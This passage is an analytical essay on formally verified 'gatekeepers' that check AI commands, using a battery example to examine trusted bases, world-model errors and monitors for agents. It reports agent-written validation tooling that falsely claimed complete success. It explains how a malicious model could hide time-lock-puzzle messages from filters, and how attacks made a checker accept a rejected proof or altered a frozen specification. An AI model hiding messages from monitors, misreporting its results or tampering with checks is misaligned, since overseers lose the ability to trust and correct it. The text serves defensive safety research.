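Erasing keys would work well for the battery if it accepted only commands signed with the gatekeeper's key. Someone who opened the gatekeeper's case would find no key to sign commands with. But the gatekeeper could no longer sign commands either, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that an adversary could exploit this to disable a device. The backup would therefore need its own key and hardware, or one attack could leave the battery with no controller.

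Tamper sensors also cannot detect a flaw that was in the chip when it left the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a demonstration in which a hidden component slowly stored charge whenever a program used a rare instruction, and eventually opened a back door. They propose protecting the manufacturing process, tracking chips afterward, and designing chips that are easier to inspect.

Some of this hardware was already in ordinary products in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that stores keys, and to similar facilities from Intel. But they listed provable tamper detection and provably valid sensors as problems for future research. In May 2026 Ammann listed verified processors and firmware as possible applications of ARIA's tools. The HACMS trials had excluded attacks that needed physical access. Engineers could therefore provide strong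 evidence that an AI cannot rewrite a gatekeeper's checker through software, but they have no comparable proof for its meters or chips.

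## Whether the gatekeeper is small enough to verify

The third requirement of 1972 was that people be able to analyse and test the mechanism completely. Supporters of the gatekeeper answer that a short program can check a proof, even though finding it may take a powerful AI and a great deal of computing. Dalrymple and colleagues put the length of such a program at a few hundred lines and concluded that people need to understand only those lines, not the AI or the proof it found.

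*The gate you can trust*, by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, describes a small working example. Two robots share a battery and move around a simulated warehouse of nine squares, one of which is a hazard. An untrusted program proposes each move and states its result. The gate recalculates the result and allows the move only if the robots are on different squares, neither is on the hazard and the battery is not below zero. The gate's trusted core has 31 lines. The warehouse has only 96 reachable states, so Tesseract could test every move from each one. The gate blocked all 672 unsafe moves and allowed all 504 safe ones.

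This is the exhaustive test that Anderson had in mind, and a cleverer program proposing the moves would not add any lines to the gate. But the same 31 lines also guarded two other simulated worlds, so they cannot contain the rules specific to each world, which are the world model. Those rules are true by definition in a simulation, but they can be wrong about a real warehouse, where a robot can skid on a wet floor.

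Larger systems may need other kinds of certificate. Nora Ammann thinks an ordinary proof may be infeasible for some neural controllers, such as one that runs a power grid. An AI could instead search for a function that measures how close the system is to danger. For the battery under its backup controller, one such function is the distance from the middle charge, |x − 50|. The backup moves the charge towards 50 by up to 10 MWh and the disturbance adds at most 5, so any distance above 10 shrinks by at least 5 at each step. The checker only has to confirm that inequality. If the function is a trained neural network, confirming the inequality for every state is much harder, and the checker must either be larger or require a detailed certificate for that step too.

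### Counting the whole trusted base

The battery's trusted base, in Lampson's sense of everything that must work, is much more than the checker.

| Part | Size | What could show that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | a few hundred lines | a proof that a computer has checked |
| Program that reads commands and certificates | short | a proof against a written description of the format |
| Safety specification | one line | the owners' judgement |
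| World model | one line | records and knowledge of the local grid |
| Charge meter | one device | calibration and comparison with other meters |
| Switch, wiring and isolation of the AI | several devices and some software | proof for the software, inspection for the rest |
| Backup controller | a few lines | a proof, if the world model is right |
| Compiler, operating system and processor | far larger than the checker | proofs for some parts, testing for others |

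The program that reads the input is easy to overlook. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that a widely used proof checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8 because of its leading zero. It therefore checked a different formula from the one in the file, and accepted a proof that the file's formula had no solution when it had one.

Two designs for AI agents come with explicit lists of what their users must trust. Even after the proof in *Containment Verification*, users must trust the safety rules, the links between the abstract model and the running program, the verification tool and its compiler, and a short piece of code that passes on the AI's actions. They must also assume that every real effect goes through the modelled interface. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) lists a parser, a policy engine, a component that tracks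 the flow of information, adapters for the tools and an audit log. The AI model is on neither list, which supports the defence of the gatekeeper. But both designs control what an agent does through software, so neither list has to include a description of a physical system such as a power grid.

Ammann writes that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For the battery, the specs and assumptions take up two lines of the table and can be written in two lines of mathematics. They are short enough to check, but one is a claim about what customers and solar panels will do.

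### Policy or mechanism

Anderson asked for a small mechanism and set no limit on the list of rights. An installation with thousands of users and thousands of files would have an access matrix with millions of cells, and its security kernel would be no harder to verify. The proof about the kernel covers any matrix:

for every matrix M, the kernel lets subject s exercise right r over object o only if r is in M(s, o).

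A proof about the gatekeeper's checker has the same form:

for every world model W and specification S, the checker passes command u only if S holds for u in W.

On this view, the world model is policy data. It could be a million lines long without violating the size requirement, because the mechanism that uses it would still be a few hundred lines.

The opposing argument is that an authority's decision can make a cell of the matrix right but cannot make the battery's model true. If the true disturbance reaches 12, the approved command of +20 takes the charge to 102, whatever the owners decided.

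A defender of the policy view could argue that access control also relies on facts. If a clerk copies the target list into the weather file, the contractor can read the list there without violating the matrix. But the reference monitor had only to enforce the listed rights, whereas the gatekeeper's owners want a guarantee about the battery.

The disagreement therefore depends on what the gatekeeper guarantees. If it guarantees only that approved commands are safe in the model, errors in the model cannot make the guarantee false. If it guarantees that the battery will not overfill, the model has to be right, and it belongs to the trusted base under Lampson's definition. Appel and colleagues took this stricter view when they counted their proof checker's description of the processor as something users had to trust.

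Including the world model does not automatically break the third requirement, because Anderson's test was whether the mechanism could be examined completely, not how long it was. An engineer can read the battery's model in a moment and work out all its consequences. But Anderson wanted the examination to establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, and studying the model cannot show whether a disturbance of 12 can happen. A long model can be more trustworthy than a short one. A processor's description, for example, runs to many lines, but the manufacturer can build the chip to match it.

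Engineers can sometimes do the same for a physical system. If they fit a connection that cannot carry more than 5 MWh per step, the limit then depends on a device that someone can test instead of on how customers behave. However, customers who need more power will not get it.

### The arithmetic of a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

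(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the battery's gatekeeper makes one decision an hour, n is 8,760 for a year. The last column of the table shows how long an error-free record must be to support each value of ε with 95 percent confidence, if the hours are independent and conditions stay the same.

| Chance of a model error per hour | Lower bound for one year | Error-free records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.42 | 3.4 years |
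| 0.00001 | 0.92 | 34 years |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 342 years |

A model that is right 99.99 percent of the time thus supports only a 42 percent guarantee of safety for the year. The real chance of safety may be much higher, because some model errors do no harm. For example, a disturbance of 7 after the command of +20 leaves the battery at 97.

Records alone are weak evidence of a very low error rate. After N hours without an error, the highest hourly error rate ε that is still plausible at the 95 percent level satisfies (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05. A year of perfect records therefore guarantees, at that confidence level, only that the chance of another error-free year is at least 5 percent. As Rushby pointed out about testing, most of the confidence in a very low error rate has to come from understanding the system.

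The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that no error has occurred so far. If ε is only the overall chance for each hour, errors might be spread so that no year has more than one. With ε at 0.0001, the chance of an error-free year would then be 1 − 0.876, or about 12 percent. If all the errors instead fell in one year out of 10,000, the chance would be 99.99 percent.

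### Measured error rates as assumptions

The same problem arises for monitors of AI agents that rely on fallible tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes sensitive material from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. A classifier gives the first file a 90 percent chance of being sensitive and the second a 20 percent chance. The removal tool fails 10 percent of the time.

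If these events are independent, sensitive material from the first file survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the merged file is sensitive is then

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of material the first file contains. The chance that this material survives could then be as high as 0.1. If its survival also never coincides with the second file being sensitive, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any transfer with a risk of 0.3 or more would allow this one under the independence assumption and block it under the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate a bound that covers every possible relation between the events, and prove that it never understates the risk.

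The proof assumes upper limits on the error rates. An engineer calculates the limit for the removal tool by testing it on sample documents and counting the failures. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot change the rate, for example by writing a document that the tool handles badly, and they leave others to test this assumption. They also trust their descriptions of what each command does to sensitive data, but agents often write and run their own programs, which nobody can describe in advance.

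On a set of command-line tasks with a risk limit of 20 percent, their method blocked every case whose worst-case risk was too high, while a method that assumed independence blocked 60 percent of them. This is good evidence that the approximation works, but not that the monitor prevents leaks in practice, because the researchers generated the error rates at random and used an exact worst-case calculation as the correct answer.

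The bound also becomes less useful as an agent does more. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5 percent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound is 100 percent, and any limit below that blocks the transfer. If the files' chances were independent, the risk would be 64 percent. There is still little research on this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce agents' behaviour, included only one study of probabilistic safety.

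### Audited and learned world models

People can write and audit a world model themselves, or train an AI to produce one from data. Dalrymple and colleagues think the manual approach, which engineers already use for aircraft controllers, gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where the model stops applying. But they doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model of the economy or an ecosystem by hand, and expect machine learning to be necessary there.

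For the battery, an audited model might put the largest possible disturbance at 5 MWh. An engineer can compare this figure with the capacity of the solar panels and the equipment of the largest customers. A learned model might use the weather and the time of day to predict a narrower range, such as 2 MWh on a calm night. The gatekeeper could then allow +28 at a charge of 70, which it would forbid under the audited model. The learned model is more useful on ordinary nights, but many learning methods produce overconfident, wrong predictions in situations unlike their training data, and an auditor may find nothing in a neural network to check against the capacity of the solar panels.

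One remedy is to have an AI write the model as a readable program. Auditors can then examine its assumptions, though Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. Another remedy is to train an AI to weigh many possible models by how well they fit the data. This expresses doubt better than a single model, but the exact calculation is usually impractical, and an approximation can miss the model that matters.

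Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so someone could check a move against the rules without understanding why the program chose it. This is a good reason to separate the model from the AI. The analogy is less helpful on whether the model is true, because people decided the rules of chess, much as they decide the contents of an access matrix, whereas a model of a power grid has to match how customers actually behave.

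### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. It ruled out certain failures from bugs in the program but did not show that the rover would land safely or that the computer's circuits would work. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

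Dickson thought the most serious AI threats were also the hardest to model. Proving that a new virus was harmless might require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body. Researchers at Google had spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

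He accepted that AI would help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help as much with models. He expected guarantees to cover approximations of the world over short periods. He also asked how anyone could know that a proof about a machine described the machine in front of them, a problem that Ammann still considered open in 2026.

Ammann replied that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. It also needs less data about the starting conditions, because it can allow for everything the engineers do not know. The battery's model already works this way, using a range for the disturbance instead of a forecast. Widening the range makes the model more likely to be true, but it also rules out more commands.

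| Largest disturbance in the model | Commands allowed at a charge of 70 | Is the backup strong enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −65 to +25 | yes |
| 10 | −60 to +20 | yes |
| 12 | −58 to +18 | no |
| 50 | −20 only | no |

Doubling the range from 5 to 10 has little downside, so Ammann's reply works well here. At 12, the gatekeeper refuses the dangerous +20, but the backup can no longer guarantee the battery's safety from every charge level. At 50, the AI has no choice of command. For a virus or a persuasive message, the engineers might have to allow for so many outcomes that the gatekeeper would refuse nearly everything. They would also need evidence for another claim about the world, that the range is wide enough.

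Ammann also relied on monitoring to catch a wrong model and on a backup to take over. With a good backup, the main controller needs a guarantee for only a few steps at a time, so Dickson's restriction to short periods matters less. This works when the first unexpected result leaves time to recover, as with a battery at 97, but not when that result is a dangerous virus the machine has just made.

Part of Dickson's criticism was aimed at a stronger claim than some of the proposals needed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating the body. The list is policy, like an access matrix, and the proof can be complete. The proof would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list, which was the threat Dickson had in mind.

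Ammann also argued, as Dalrymple and colleagues did, that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least exposes them to criticism. This is a strong reason to prefer a gatekeeper to a safety measure with hidden assumptions, but writing assumptions down does not make them more likely to be true.

### Outputs that no filter can judge

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that a malicious language model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The result depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

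To create a puzzle, someone multiplies two primes p and q to get n, picks a number r and asks for r raised to the power 2ᵗ, modulo n (the remainder after division by n). A solver who does not know the primes has to start with r and square t times. The creator can first reduce the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The creator finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a huge t, the difference can be years of computing.

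A language model makes random choices as it writes. The malicious model uses these choices to encode a puzzle, and a hidden message that only the solution can unlock, in text that looks like ordinary output. Ball and colleagues define the harm of the text by the hidden message. A filter that cannot solve the puzzle cannot tell whether there is a message, even if it runs for longer than the model did.

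Ball and colleagues concluded that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but this does not follow for a gatekeeper that refuses any output without a proof. Their result is that a filter cannot distinguish harmless outputs from malicious ones, so it must accept both at almost the same rate. If it accepts nearly all the harmless outputs, it also accepts nearly all the malicious ones, and to accept no malicious outputs it must refuse nearly all the harmless ones. Their theorem about prompts excluded the trivial case of a filter that rejects everything. A gatekeeper is meant to refuse when evidence is missing, so the result limits its usefulness and not its safety.

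A certificate may restore some of that usefulness, because the theorem covers filters that see only the prompt and the answer. For example, an honest model might come with a proof that a known program produced the text from random numbers chosen by the gate, which would leave the model no freedom to hide a puzzle in the text.

The theorem hardly matters for the battery's commands. Ball and colleagues note that filtering outputs is trivial where harm is easy to recognise, and the checker can judge a command with two sums. The theorem matters more for messages to the battery's operator, because their harm depends on how a person reacts. In the theorem, neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm. A gatekeeper checks against a written specification, and a valid proof gives no protection against harm that the specification or the world model leaves out.

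Commands can carry hidden messages too. When the charge is 70, the AI can choose among 91 whole-number commands, so each command can convey about 6.5 bits. Ammann suggested also requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only acceptable one. If the specification demanded the permitted command that brings the charge closest to a target set by the owners, the AI could only give that command or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit.

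Static checks of whole programs face a separate limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture. More generally, any sound set of rules that takes n bits to write down fails to certify some safe program of about n bits, so a larger trusted part can approve more programs but never all the safe ones.

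This also limits how useful a gatekeeper can be, but a gatekeeper does not need to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can work if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The battery's owners might require it to admit only a few simple controllers. The difficult cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but an adversary can construct them.

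### Whether cheap proofs let the trusted part grow

Anderson's standard for a small mechanism depended on how much people could verify, and AI has greatly increased that amount. Philipp's work shows what can now be done. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and relies on a solver called z3 to check that there is no counterexample. Verus is therefore only as reliable as z3, a large program in which researchers have found dozens of errors of a kind that can let a false proof pass.

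Philipp had AI agents modify z3 to supply a certificate with each such answer. The agents also wrote verified checkers for the certificates. They produced 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. A person reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed to verify 20 programs, three of which were the checkers themselves.

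One checker has 45,908 lines of Rust, close to the size of the VAX security kernel, whose builders never completed even its formal specification. By Anderson's standard, the checker can still count as small if a proof covers all of it. The trusted mechanism can therefore be larger when proofs are easy to produce, provided that whatever checks those proofs can itself be completely analyzed.

The proofs did not cover some of the software, including compilers, part of Verus, the programs that read the input and the code that prints the verdict. Nor did they establish that the specifications were right. "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it", Philipp writes. AI agents had written a formal description of the language Verus uses to prepare its formulas, and the description failed four of six independent reviews. The agents' own validation tool reported complete success every time. In the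 fourth review, a reviewer used an error to get a false claim through the whole system.

When Philipp tested the system with attacks, the checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. One attack made a checker report a rejected proof as verified. Another used an ordinary shell command to change a specification that was supposed to be frozen. Philipp fixed the gaps, but the safeguards still ran under the same operating-system account as the agents. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agents they reviewed, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

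A program with a complete proof can still contain a trap door if its specification allows one. The central theorem about one of Philipp's checkers is that whatever it accepts is true. A checker that secretly refused all valid proofs on a certain day would satisfy that theorem. Likewise, a specification for the battery's gatekeeper that requires only that approved commands be safe would allow it to refuse every command and leave the battery to its backup.

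When proofs take little effort to produce, it also becomes practical to reason about much larger world models. This is a mixed benefit, because AI agents might prove thousands of theorems about a model of a national grid too detailed for any team of auditors to read. A better use would be to have the agents look for the weakest assumption that still supports the guarantee. For the battery and its backup, the weakest assumption is that disturbances never exceed 10 MWh. An engineer then has one number to compare with the equipment on the grid, and must do so without a proof.
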